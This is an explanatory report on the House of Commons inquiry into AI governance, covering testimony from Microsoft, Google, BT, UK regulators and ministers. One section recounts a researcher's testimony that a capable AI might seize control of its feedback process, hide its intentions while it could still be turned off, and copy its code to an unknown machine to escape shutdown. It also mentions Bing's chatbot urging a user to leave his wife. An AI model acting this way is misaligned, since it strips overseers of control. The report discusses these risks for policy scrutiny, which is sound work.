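# What technology companies, regulators and ministers told the House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI

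## The inquiry, the policy it examined and the witnesses it called

A committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the British Parliament, held an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024. It set out to examine how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and the merits of the government's proposals. The committee heard 33 witnesses in public, received more than 100 written submissions, and published an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024. The witnesses included managers from Google, Microsoft and BT, senior people from four regulators, and the cabinet minister responsible for AI.

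The subject changed considerably during the inquiry. According to UK Parliament, written evidence was due by 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the final report came out, the government had published a policy on AI regulation, hosted an international summit on AI safety, founded an institute to test AI models and called a general election.

### What a select committee can and cannot do

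A select committee is a small cross-party group of MPs that the House of Commons appoints to examine one area of government. The committee behind this inquiry scrutinises the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government created in February 2023 and made responsible for AI policy. It began the inquiry as the Science and Technology Committee and became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after DSIT's creation. Greg Clark, Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells, chaired the committee. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 22 February shows that another Conservative, Aaron Bell, took the chair in Clark's absence when Google, Microsoft and BT appeared. Six of the committee's eleven members were Conservatives, four were from Labour and one was from the Scottish National Party.

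The committee could question witnesses, publish their answers and make recommendations, to which the government then replied, but it could not change the law or give DSIT orders. Answers given at public hearings are called oral evidence, and Parliament publishes them in transcripts with numbered questions. In this inquiry the numbering continued across hearings, from Q1 on 25 January 2023 to Q822 on 13 December 2023, so "Q539" refers to a single exchange, in which Clark asked the head of Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether it felt equipped to regulate AI.

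The committee had limited power to compel witnesses. As Hannah White explains in *In contempt?*, an Institute for Government article, the Commons has delegated to its departmental committees a power to "send for persons, papers and records". This lets them compel witnesses within the United Kingdom to attend and answer questions, but not members of either House or the Crown, which includes ministers. The committee could therefore have summoned a manager in Google's London office, but not Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, whose appearance depended on her willingness to come.

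The power to summon witnesses is weaker than it sounds, even against private citizens. If a witness refuses a formal order, the committee has to ask the House itself to order attendance, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* reports that Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, turned down another committee's invitation and then defied its formal order. The same article describes two witnesses who had deliberately misled a committee; the House responded in October 2016 by admonishing them. A UK Parliament transcript records that when the Commons Privileges Committee later drew up proposals for enforcing the power, it chose not to seek new means of making witnesses answer once they were in the room. A company witness who attended but answered vaguely ran little risk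 beyond looking evasive, and it seems sensible to read the testimony with that in mind.

### The policy under examination

On 29 March 2023 the government set out its plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). This was a white paper, the form in which British governments publish policy they mean to pursue, often ahead of legislation. Donelan presented it to Parliament and wrote the foreword. It rests on five principles for the development and use of AI in every part of the economy:

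- the safety of AI systems, along with their security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, as far as is appropriate
- fairness
- accountability for AI, and governance of it
- contestability and redress

The last of these is the least self-explanatory. *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, a UK government press release from the same month, describes it as clear routes for people to dispute harmful outcomes or decisions that AI generates.

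DSIT asked existing regulators to apply the principles, each within its own field, rather than proposing a new AI regulator. This is generally called the sectoral approach. DSIT reasoned that the risk of AI depends on how it is used. In the foreword, Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. A regulator that already knows medicine or finance should be better placed to judge the difference than a body that knows only AI. DSIT also relied on British law being largely technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates outcomes or conduct whatever technology is used, so a lender that may not discriminate may not use an algorithm to do so.

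An obvious weakness of such a scheme is that AI systems cross the boundaries between regulators. Four of them already coordinated their work on digital matters through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). An earlier government policy paper, published in 2022 before DSIT existed, had envisaged only a small coordinating layer on top of the regulators. Respondents to that paper often argued for more, and in the white paper DSIT promised a set of central support functions, at first from within government. Officials there would

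- monitor how well the framework was working,
- assess AI risks across the economy,
- scan the horizon for new technology,
- support test environments for new products,
- educate businesses and the public, and
- keep British rules compatible with those abroad.

The principles had no legal force. DSIT argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances. It did expect to introduce a statutory duty after an initial period, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. Regulators would have to take the principles into account but would still use their own judgement in each case. In the same paragraph, DSIT added that it would not introduce the duty if its monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

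DSIT described the existing law as a "complex patchwork" and reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-cutting rules created uncertainty. It also acknowledged that some regulators had little capacity or AI expertise, which could make enforcement uneven. It planned to give regulators the principles and initial guidance on applying them within six months. The first version of that guidance came out on 6 February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper.

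### The interim report and the government's reply

The committee's first verdict came on 31 August 2023, in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its opening paragraph was the work of ChatGPT, as the MPs revealed in the second. They then set out twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet:

1. **Bias:** AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable.
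2. **Privacy:** it can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want.
3. **Misrepresentation:** it can fake a person's words, conduct or opinions.
4. **Access to data:** few organisations hold the very large datasets that the most powerful AI needs.
5. **Access to compute:** few can afford the computing power.
6. **Black box:** some models cannot explain their results.
7. **Open source:** open code may help transparency and innovation, while proprietary code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate.
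8. **Intellectual property and copyright:** some models make use of other people's work.
9. **Liability:** it is unsettled whether developers answer for harm that others do with their tools.
10. **Employment:** AI will disrupt jobs.
11. **International coordination:** the technology is global and regulation is mostly national.
12. **Existential risk:** some people think AI is a major threat to human life.

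Witnesses generally used "open-source model" to mean one that its developer has made fully available for anyone to run and modify, which goes further than publishing some of the code.

The MPs thought the sectoral approach a sensible starting point, largely because new regulatory bodies take time to build, but they thought the white paper already risked falling behind the technology. One of the two recommendations that matter most for the hearings that followed was a gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the resources and legal powers to apply the principles to AI. DSIT had used the same phrase in the white paper to mean tracking emerging technology trends.

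The other was a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, the list of laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. The committee argued that this session would be the last before a general election, and that if the government did not legislate then, no new law was likely until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone followed in practice. The MPs thought the due-regard duty alone was enough to justify a bill. They were less impressed by calls to pause AI development, which they doubted anyone could deliver. They thought it irresponsible to ignore AI leaders who asked for regulation, but added that companies with a strong position sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers.

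The King's Speech contained no AI bill. On 16 November, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's formal reply to *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) as a special report. The government said it did not want to rush and preferred to learn about the capabilities and risks of models before legislating. It also said it was setting up a central function to monitor AI risk, according to the law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update*.

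By then the government's attention had moved towards frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the start of November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and established the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates such models (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). The committee understood that developers had agreed at the summit to let the institute test new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them to the public. The MPs could therefore ask about this pre-deployment testing in the last two hearings, a subject that had hardly existed when the inquiry began.

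### Who gave evidence, and when

The full witness list appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the final report. The witnesses from industry, the regulators and the government were these:

| Date in 2023 | Witnesses and posts held | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Katherine Holden, Head of Data Analytics, AI and Digital Identity, techUK; Manish Patel, CEO, Jiva.ai | Q55–96 |
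| 22 February | Jen Gennai, Google's Director of Responsible Innovation; Hugh Milward, Microsoft UK's General Manager for corporate, external and legal affairs; Adrian Joseph, BT Group's Chief Data and AI Officer | Q97–143 |
| 25 October | Melanie Dawes, Chief Executive, Ofcom; Will Hayter, Senior Director, Digital Markets Unit, CMA | Q539–601 |
| 25 October | John Edwards, Information Commissioner, ICO; Kate Jones, Chief Executive, DRCF; Jessica Rusu, Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer, FCA | Q602–652 |
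| 8 November | Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit; Emran Mian, DSIT's Director General for digital technologies and telecoms | Q653–755 |
| 13 December | Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State, DSIT; Sarah Munby, Permanent Secretary, DSIT | Q756–822 |

techUK is a trade body for technology companies, and Jiva.ai is a small firm with an algorithm for spotting possible prostate cancer in MRI scans. The other 19 witnesses included academics, lawyers, teachers and examiners, a drug-discovery company, the music industry, the actors' union Equity and the Metropolitan Police.

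Both industry sessions took place before the white paper came out. The notice for the February hearing, the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), still refers to a "forthcoming" white paper. In their interim report, the MPs nonetheless quoted Gennai and Milward as supportive voices from industry when discussing the white paper. The two had given evidence in February, five weeks before DSIT published it, so they cannot have been endorsing the published text. The regulators, the officials and Donelan all spoke after both the white paper and the interim report, so they could answer for the policy as it stood.

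No one from DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, gave oral evidence. DeepMind sent a written submission (GAI0100), which the committee drew on in its interim report for the company's view that legal responsibility should be spread along the supply chain. Google, Microsoft and BT also sent written evidence. Google's oral witness, Gennai, appeared about two months before Google merged DeepMind with its own Brain research unit to form Google DeepMind in April 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear among the witnesses or the written submissions, so the MPs never publicly questioned OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The closest they came was questioning Milward of Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. Committee members also met private companies on a visit to Boston and Washington, but those meetings produced no transcript.

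Donelan was the only minister to appear. The committee's final report refers to hearing from "Government Ministers", but its witness list includes only one; Clifford was an adviser, and Mian and Munby were civil servants. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence session* (2023), the notice for 13 December, allotted roughly the first hour of her morning session to AI and the rest to DSIT's other work, from quantum technologies to European research programmes.

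The inquiry held no hearings in 2024. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcripts* has nine entries, the last from 18 December 2023. The government's policy continued to develop for more than five months after that without the committee questioning any witnesses about it. In February 2024 DSIT confirmed that the principles would stay non-statutory for the time being, agreed to review gaps in regulators' powers, and announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise. The committee had to base its conclusions about these developments on published documents, press reports and what witnesses had told it the year before.

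Five members, all Conservatives, agreed the final report on 23 May 2024, with Stephen Metcalfe in the chair. They judged the £10 million "clearly insufficient", urged the next government to be ready to legislate, and asked for the names of any developers that had refused the institute access to their models. The Labour government that took office in July replied on 10 January 2025.

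## What Microsoft, Google and BT said about risk and regulation

The technology companies mostly wanted the government to keep its existing approach. At the hearing of 22 February 2023, Hugh Milward of Microsoft, Jen Gennai of Google and Adrian Joseph of BT all backed broad principles that each sector would apply in its own way. They differed more about other countries' approaches. Milward called the EU "a model of how not to do it" (Q143), while Joseph thought parts of the EU's approach were worth looking at, along with Singapore's.

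### Regulating the use rather than the AI

Milward kept returning to one idea: the law should control what people do with AI and leave the AI itself alone. He first raised it when Aaron Bell, in the chair, asked about political bias in ChatGPT (Q103). The fullest version came in reply to Graham Stringer, a Labour member who was worried about AI in the hands of the Chinese state. Pieced together from the Science and Technology Committee's transcript, the reasoning runs like this:

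1. The same technology serves very different purposes. Milward said that facial recognition could spot a cancer in a scan, find a missing child, identify a military target or pick out citizens whom a regime wants to detain (Q120).
2. If Parliament restricted the technology, patients would lose the cancer scans for the sake of stopping the surveillance.
3. Restrictions on use avoid this, because a supplier can license the technology for one purpose and refuse it for another.
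4. Parliament has no power over AI that China develops, but it can control how anyone uses that AI in the UK, so it matters less where a system comes from (Q119).
5. Rules on use also last longer. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member, had compared simple algorithms to a Model T Ford and advanced ones to a Bugatti Veyron. Milward replied that the same rules would cover both, and any better car that someone invented later (Q140).

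Reading a scan is really a job for image recognition in general, not facial recognition, but the point survives the slip.

This point has considerable merit, and DSIT based its case for the sectoral approach, published five weeks later, on much the same one. Manish Patel of Jiva.ai had also given the Science and Technology Committee a practical reason, on 25 January, for not writing rules around a particular technique (Q95). He estimated that around 93% of people in AI used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data through layers of simple connected units. If researchers found something better, rules written for neural networks would no longer apply.

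Milward gave the facial-recognition example after Stringer asked whether he worried about the Chinese state using Microsoft's AI to repress the Uyghurs. Milward said he did, and that Microsoft's licences restrict what customers may do. The example doesn't quite answer the question, because a British law on how AI is used would not apply in Xinjiang. Any protection there would have to come from Microsoft refusing to supply the technology. A government that wanted the power to block supply would need export controls, which restrict the technology rather than its use.

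General-purpose models are a bigger problem for the argument. A facial-recognition system does little harm until a customer installs it, and the supplier usually knows who the customer is. Suppose a language model can, among thousands of other things, help someone make a biological weapon. It has that capability as soon as training ends, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Making such a weapon is already a crime, so a new rule against that use would add very little, and the people most likely to break it are unlikely to care. Licence terms don't help if a thief copies the model or the developer has published it for anyone to download. Testing before release and good security would help, but those are duties on the developer.

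Milward's scheme would place rather few duties on Microsoft. He described the company as making Lego blocks that its customers build into products (Q114), and rules on use fall mainly on the customers. He may still be right, but MPs had reason to want the same argument from someone with less at stake. He also did not hold to the argument completely. When Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked about harms, he said social media companies would never solve their problems with moderators alone and had to deal with the algorithm as well (Q128). When Butler asked whether this was a case against letting companies regulate themselves, he went back to regulating the use (Q129).

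Microsoft's position changed within months. In May 2023 it proposed that governments license highly capable models, which means regulating the AI as well as its use.

A fuller account of that position comes from evidence to a separate House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 14 November, Owen Larter, who directed Microsoft's public policy on responsible AI, kept Milward's approach of regulating applications sector by sector under existing law. But he wanted licences for models more capable than those of the day. Developers would have to test a model thoroughly before release, deal with the risks they found, protect it from theft and share information with governments. He would also license the operators of the data centres used to train and run such models. Rob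 Sherman of Meta, appearing alongside him, objected that only large companies could cope with licensing. He preferred to have developers assess their own models against agreed standards and document the results for a regulator to check afterwards. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, stayed closer to what Milward had said in February. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 21 November, he called AI "too important a technology not to regulate", but favoured regulating it by sector because the public is affected by the finished system, including its guard rails, and not by the model alone. He did not ask for licences, but he wanted outside bodies such as the AI Safety Institute to assess the risks of models, and said that testing had to continue after release.

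Even where rules on use suit the problem, regulators need to be able to apply them. Katherine Holden of techUK supported the government's plans in January, provided that regulators had the capacity to identify high-risk uses and a formal way of coordinating, perhaps through an expanded DRCF (Q82). She also asked for a map of the existing rules, showing overlaps and gaps, because small companies were struggling to make sense of them (Q84). The committee recommended a similar gap analysis seven months later. Patel said that the healthcare regulators he dealt with had the expertise but not enough people.

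Holden was less hostile to the EU than Milward. She thought its fixed list of high-risk applications would soon be out of date, but she warned that the AI Act would apply to any company whose systems produced outputs in the EU, wherever it was based, so British rules needed some alignment with it (Q89). Butler thought this was contradictory (Q91), though a trade body can reasonably dislike a law and still want its members to face only one set of requirements.

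### The safeguards the companies described

Microsoft was building ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, Bing. Less than a week before the hearing, Kevin Roose of the New York Times had published a long conversation in which Bing's chatbot eventually told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Milward said that such problems were concerning and that Microsoft had changed the system extremely quickly (Q102).

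Milward described a gradual release in which engineers tested the product first, then volunteers inside the company, then small but growing numbers of people from a waiting list (Q131–132). He argued that Microsoft could not develop such a product in secret because it would get it wrong, and that it had learned from the Bing episode only by letting people use the product. Bell asked whether Microsoft had known beforehand that the Bing episode could happen, and did not get a direct answer. Butler asked whether the testers were a diverse group, and Milward did not know (Q133).

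Releasing a system and repairing it later is a reasonable way to deal with an embarrassing chatbot, but it works less well for faults that stay hidden or that nobody can reverse. Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, had told the MPs in January that putting a system through tests would not help much to show whether it would do something truly catastrophic (Q36).

Gennai described more elaborate checks at Google. Her team used adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a product violate each of the company's AI principles (Q107). They looked for bias first in the training data, where English is heavily over-represented, then in the model's treatment of different groups, and finally in the near-finished product, with help from civil rights organisations (Q127). Google also produced model cards, which she compared to nutrition labels, to explain in ordinary words what a model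 is meant to do (Q126). She acknowledged that it was hard to say any product would ever be fully fair, and that Google had not solved hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Joseph said that lawyers and technologists at BT reviewed each new AI capability together, and that a new platform checked for biased data and cut the time needed to put AI into service from about 180 days to about 20.

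The MPs had no independent way to check these accounts at the hearing, and none of the three witnesses gave figures for how often their tests caught a problem. Good results can also mislead. Patel told the committee about an algorithm that seemed to diagnose breast cancer very accurately from MRI images, but closer analysis showed it was relying on one corner of each image, where the diagnosis was already printed (Q59).

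In her firmest promise, Gennai said Google's principles ruled out building four kinds of application: technology that causes overall harm, weapons, surveillance, and anything that violates international norms or human rights (Q120). Google's published wording was narrower, excluding only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The promise still went further than Milward's argument, because it covered development as well as use. In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and dropped the list, which it was free to do because the promise was voluntary.

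UK lawmakers have also accused Google DeepMind of breaking its 2024 transparency commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*. In a written answer that July, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

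### Planning algorithms and the off switch

One exchange at the February hearing returned to Cohen's evidence. He had told MPs that AI more capable than humans could kill everyone, and explained how (Q28). A trainer can teach a dog by giving it treats when it does the right thing, but a bear would probably just take the bag of treats. Developers train many AI systems in a broadly similar way, with feedback, and a system that could outwit them might get more positive feedback by seizing control of the process than by doing its task. It would then use as much energy as it could to keep that control, leaving none for people.

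Cohen did not think this applied to all AI. Systems that only make predictions or imitate people seemed safe to him in this respect, and he wanted rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" (Q30). This is nearly the opposite of Milward's position, since it would restrict certain designs regardless of their intended use. Stephen Metcalfe suggested simply turning the system off. Cohen replied that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still do that, and might first copy its code to a machine that nobody knew about (Q35). Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic.

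Four weeks later, though, Metcalfe asked the companies what would happen if an AI decided that humans were hampering its task and removed them from the loop (Q135). Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher who led an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, because her principles had lasted while the science changed. In 1984 her committee recommended a licensing body and a ban on research on embryos beyond 14 days, and Parliament enacted both in 1990. The example was an odd choice for him, because those rules govern what scientists may do in the laboratory, long before anyone has a product to use.

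Fletcher then asked whether anyone should turn on a long-term planning algorithm without knowing how to turn it off (Q141). Her example was a system that sets out to cure climate change and concludes that it should get rid of cows. Milward said Microsoft was not developing a long-term planning algorithm, and that he did not know what one was or who in a company like his would be developing one. He thought Parliament should deal with the most common problems while keeping an eye on the extreme ones. Gennai was not worried about AI getting out of control, because humans set its objective, choose its data and monitor it. Joseph relied on human oversight and on other models to check the results, and said that "the ultimate black box is our brain" (Q142).

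Gennai's answer misses Cohen's concern. Cohen agreed that humans set the objective, but worried that a capable system may pursue it in a way they never intended. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who gave evidence with Cohen, had told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then started pushing children in (Q10). Patel was readier than the larger companies to accept Fletcher's point. When she asked him in January whether the industry would need to build in some means of shutting down planning systems, he said it probably would at some point (Q96). On Joseph's human in the loop, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in its final report that such a person "may be unequal to the power and complexity of the AI model".

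Milward's answer may well have been accurate in February 2023. He worked in corporate affairs and said he might not be the best person to ask, and Microsoft was then looking to OpenAI, a separate company, for its language models. That answer would be much harder to give now. Microsoft has a Superintelligence team, whose leader, Ali Farhadi, discussed building the company's own frontier models and becoming self-sufficient in AI in Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that its new base model outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after training on a quarter of the computing power, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). One of the company's aims is to build medical superintelligence, as stated in the title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*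 (2026).

Microsoft is putting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, onto Windows computers, and *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. None of this proves that Microsoft is building the kind of agent Cohen described. The company has moved some way from the idea that only the use of AI needs rules. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the company's own models.

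### The "arms race" and a British language model

Bell asked Joseph whether the big companies were in an arms race (Q108). Joseph said they had been in one for 10 or even 20 years, buying start-ups and hiring experts, and that China was in it too. Shares in Baidu, the Chinese search company, had risen 15% the day before on plans to add language models to its search results. He feared that Britain would be left behind, with consequences for cyber-security and healthcare. He sat on the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised ministers, and it had written to the government to urge national investment in large language models. When Metcalfe invited each witness to make one request, Joseph, whose own company is British, asked for help for British companies, saying that otherwise the country would have handed control to big tech "in a very significant way" (Q143).

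Osborne had used the same phrase in January to argue nearly the opposite. According to him, Google, under pressure from OpenAI, had publicly said it was willing to "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools (Q24). He wanted to rule out such races, between companies and between the United States and China, as soon as possible (Q46), whereas Joseph wanted Britain to move faster in the race already under way. None of the MPs asked Gennai about Osborne's claim about Google, which was a missed chance because she was in charge of the company's safeguards.

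Joseph had support from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and fellow member of the AI Council, who spoke straight after the companies (Q145). She accepted that Britain could not compete with Google and Microsoft at what they were already doing, but argued for a sovereign model, one under British control, for particular uses. A model trained on NHS records would learn from data that she considered far more trustworthy than the open internet. She also doubted that the country should depend on foreign technology for something so powerful. She thought private money was available but government backing was missing.

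Some of the economic claims behind this enthusiasm were doubtful. Holden had told the committee in January that AI could add 10% to British GDP by the end of 2030. Bell worked out that this meant an extra 1% of growth a year, when Britain had long struggled to grow much more than 1.5% a year in total (Q77). Holden said the figure came from research for the government, but she could not say how much growth AI had produced so far. Greg Clark asked her to write to the committee on both points.

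Asked about a sovereign model on 13 December, Michelle Donelan answered "No" for the government (Q793). Ministers were planning a shared computing resource for AI research, which could ease one of the obstacles to building models in Britain. But when Clark asked whether it would serve academics or small companies, Donelan said the department was still working that out, according to the UK Parliament transcript (Q797).

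## What the regulators said about their powers and staff

Both Milward's plan to regulate the use of AI and DSIT's white paper needed regulators with the powers and staff to carry them out. The MPs questioned four regulators on 25 October 2023. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post, and gained powers over social media and search engines the next day. The CMA enforces competition and consumer law, the ICO covers any use of personal data, and the FCA regulates financial firms and markets. Kate Jones spoke for the DRCF, their joint forum, which has no powers of its own.

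According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Clark first asked Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, whether she felt equipped to regulate AI. She said the short answer was yes, though nobody knew how the technology would disrupt the markets Ofcom oversees (Q539). The others were at least as confident.

### Laws that don't mention AI

They all gave roughly the same reason, that their laws are technology-neutral. Dawes said Parliament had asked Ofcom to oversee certain services on behalf of the public, and that this job does not change when the technology does. Will Hayter of the CMA pointed to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then before Parliament, which would let the CMA set rules for companies with "strategic market status". This status requires substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, which an AI company could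 have as easily as a search engine (Q562). John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said data protection law already applied to everyone who handles personal data in building or using AI, and that its principles closely matched those in the white paper (Q602, Q610). Jessica Rusu of the FCA said a financial firm is responsible for how its technology affects customers, whether it built the technology or bought it (Q639).

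This is a good argument, but it shows only that regulators can oversee AI in areas where they already have authority, and some harms may occur outside those areas.

Three of the four were also relying on bills that had not yet become law. The Online Safety Act received Royal Assent the day after the hearing, but its duties on illegal content began only in March 2025, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation by mid-2027. The CMA's digital markets powers started in January 2025. The data protection bill that Edwards was relying on fell when the government called the 2024 election, and Parliament passed a successor the following year. William Malcolm of the ICO still described its powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses as "coming in" when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*,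 2026).

### The faked recording of Keir Starmer

Clark tested Dawes's answer by asking about deepfakes, realistic fakes of a person's words or appearance (Q545). Dawes said that Ofcom could act if a broadcaster put one out, but that it had no general remit over false information, apart from a new duty to make platforms tackle foreign interference in elections. Clark was surprised that Ofcom had endorsed a non-statutory approach in its written evidence when it lacked that general remit. The evidence cited flexibility and less risk of overlap or conflict with existing regimes, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulators confident they are ready for AI safety governance*.

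Dawes thought she and Clark were talking at cross-purposes, because a legal duty to follow the white paper's principles would not give Ofcom any power over deepfakes (Q549). If Parliament wanted Ofcom to tackle a new harm, it would have to change the law for that sector. She was right, because a duty to have due regard affects only how regulators use their existing powers. She answered Clark's second complaint less well. The last King's Speech before the election was two weeks away, and he wanted Ofcom to tell the government which powers it lacked (Q550). Dawes said Ofcom was researching how people get news from social media and would make recommendations the next year.

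Katherine Fletcher then brought up a faked audio clip of Keir Starmer, who was leader of the opposition at the time. MPs had told each other on WhatsApp not to share it. She asked whether it was true that nobody in the country could order social media companies to take it down, and Dawes confirmed this (Q558). The new Act would let Ofcom hold the biggest platforms to their own terms and conditions on disinformation, but it would not force them to have such terms. The tools would not be ready before the election.

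In 2026 Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom still had no power over legal disinformation aimed at adults, and that he knew of no other British body with that power. Ofcom can use the foreign interference offence only if it has reasonable grounds for tracing the material to a foreign actor. Breeze said some platforms were acting on disinformation anyway because an EU law covers it.

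Parliament debated disinformation at length and deliberately left it out of the Act to protect freedom of expression. A regulator with the power to remove fake speeches by politicians would need to decide quickly, perhaps during an election campaign, which recordings were fake, and there are decent reasons not to want that. A gap analysis could have identified this gap without settling whether to close it.

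### Looking for gaps

The committee had recommended a gap analysis in its interim report two months earlier. Hayter said the CMA had carried one out, "in effect" (Q573). When Dawn Butler pressed him for something to add to the bill, he named one missing power. The bill let the CMA investigate algorithms in its digital markets work but not in its ordinary competition and consumer work (Q563). Clark asked several times whether there was anything else, then complained of "a kind of sluggishness" (Q578). Hayter replied that he was not being evasive and the bill reflected years of work with the government.

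That seems honest, but it doesn't fully answer Clark's question. The bill drew on advice the CMA gave in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The CMA had since published a report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models used in such products, and Clark wanted to know whether the bill would let the CMA enforce the report's principles.

Edwards told the MPs that there was "in no sense, a regulatory lacuna" (Q602). He later said that the ICO had not specifically done a gap analysis against the white paper (Q614). He believed it would have noticed any gaps while working on the data bill, but he saw value in a review of the whole economy. Rusu was content with the FCA's powers. She relied in particular on its consumer duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers, and on a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable (Q612).

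Each regulator answered for its own field, so a harm outside every regulator's field would not appear in any of these answers. In spring 2024, at DSIT's request, all four published plans for AI, which mostly explained how their existing powers fitted the principles.

Adequate powers can also be slow to use. Aaron Bell asked how the CMA would deal with a product that had become important within three weeks of its launch (Q584). Hayter said that deciding on strategic market status would often take the full nine months that the bill allowed. He was about right. The CMA opened its first case, on Google's search services, in January 2025 and designated the company that October, just inside the limit. Decisions on Apple's and Google's mobile platforms took about as long. Bell's worry was still reasonable, because the first designation came almost two years after the hearing, and a designation only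 allows the CMA to start imposing requirements. The CMA included Google's AI-written search summaries in the search designation but left out Gemini, the company's chatbot.

In January 2026 another Commons committee, the Treasury Committee, criticised the FCA's contentment. It concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers to serious harm by waiting to see how AI developed in finance. It asked the FCA for practical guidance on applying existing rules, which suggests that the MPs were more worried about how the FCA used its powers than about whether it had enough. A review by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, came closer to identifying a gap. The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) reports that he recommended the FCA examine whether general-purpose chatbots need financial regulation, as people increasingly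 use them for decisions about money.

### Staff and pay

Clark doubted that the regulators had enough people to keep up with the companies. The figures they gave him count rather different things:

| Body | Staff in October 2023 | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | About 50 of 1,350 | Specialists in data science and machine learning (Q541) |
| Ofcom | About 350 of 1,350 | Everyone working on online safety (Q541) |
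| FCA | 75 | Advanced analytics staff, in a data and technology division of about 500 (Q642) |
| DRCF | 18 | The central unit, which borrows others from its members for projects (Q592) |

Edwards and Hayter gave no figure for AI staff. Dawes thought Ofcom's 50 AI staff were enough for now (Q542). But she said the Treasury had capped the budget for Ofcom's older duties in cash terms for many years, and that any new work on AI would need new money (Q543).

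Recruiting was harder for Hayter, because the CMA pays civil service salaries. Carol Monaghan, the committee's Scottish National Party member, asked why it could not match the technology companies. He said matching them would require multiplying the CMA's budget by 10, which would probably not be a responsible use of public money (Q596). The CMA could offer some allowances for specialists and interesting work in the public interest, but he said that "sometimes money talks". Dawes, a former civil servant, called civil service salaries uncompetitive. She said Ofcom had a little more freedom over pay and was hiring well from universities and research institutes. The hardest people to find were in cyber-security, not AI (Q556).

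In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators with AI. Edwards had mentioned a review by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, which found that an AI company might have to deal with up to 27 or 30 regulators (Q623). Split equally among that many, the money would have come to about £350,000 each. The committee thought the sum clearly insufficient and, in explaining why, compared it with the UK revenues of leading AI developers, according to its announcement on WiredGov. It wanted the next government to agree further funding with the regulators, Tech Monitor reported.

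None of the witnesses in October had asked for more money for their existing duties, so the committee went further than the regulators' evidence. Later evidence mostly supports the committee. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, only about 10 more than Dawes's figure if both figures cover the same people. Meanwhile, Ofcom had become responsible for an estimated 150,000 online services. Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to meet the challenge. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), did not say the same of the EHRC. Its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, and the government had not held its promised talks about regulators' future AI needs, at least not with the EHRC.

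### How they would examine an algorithm

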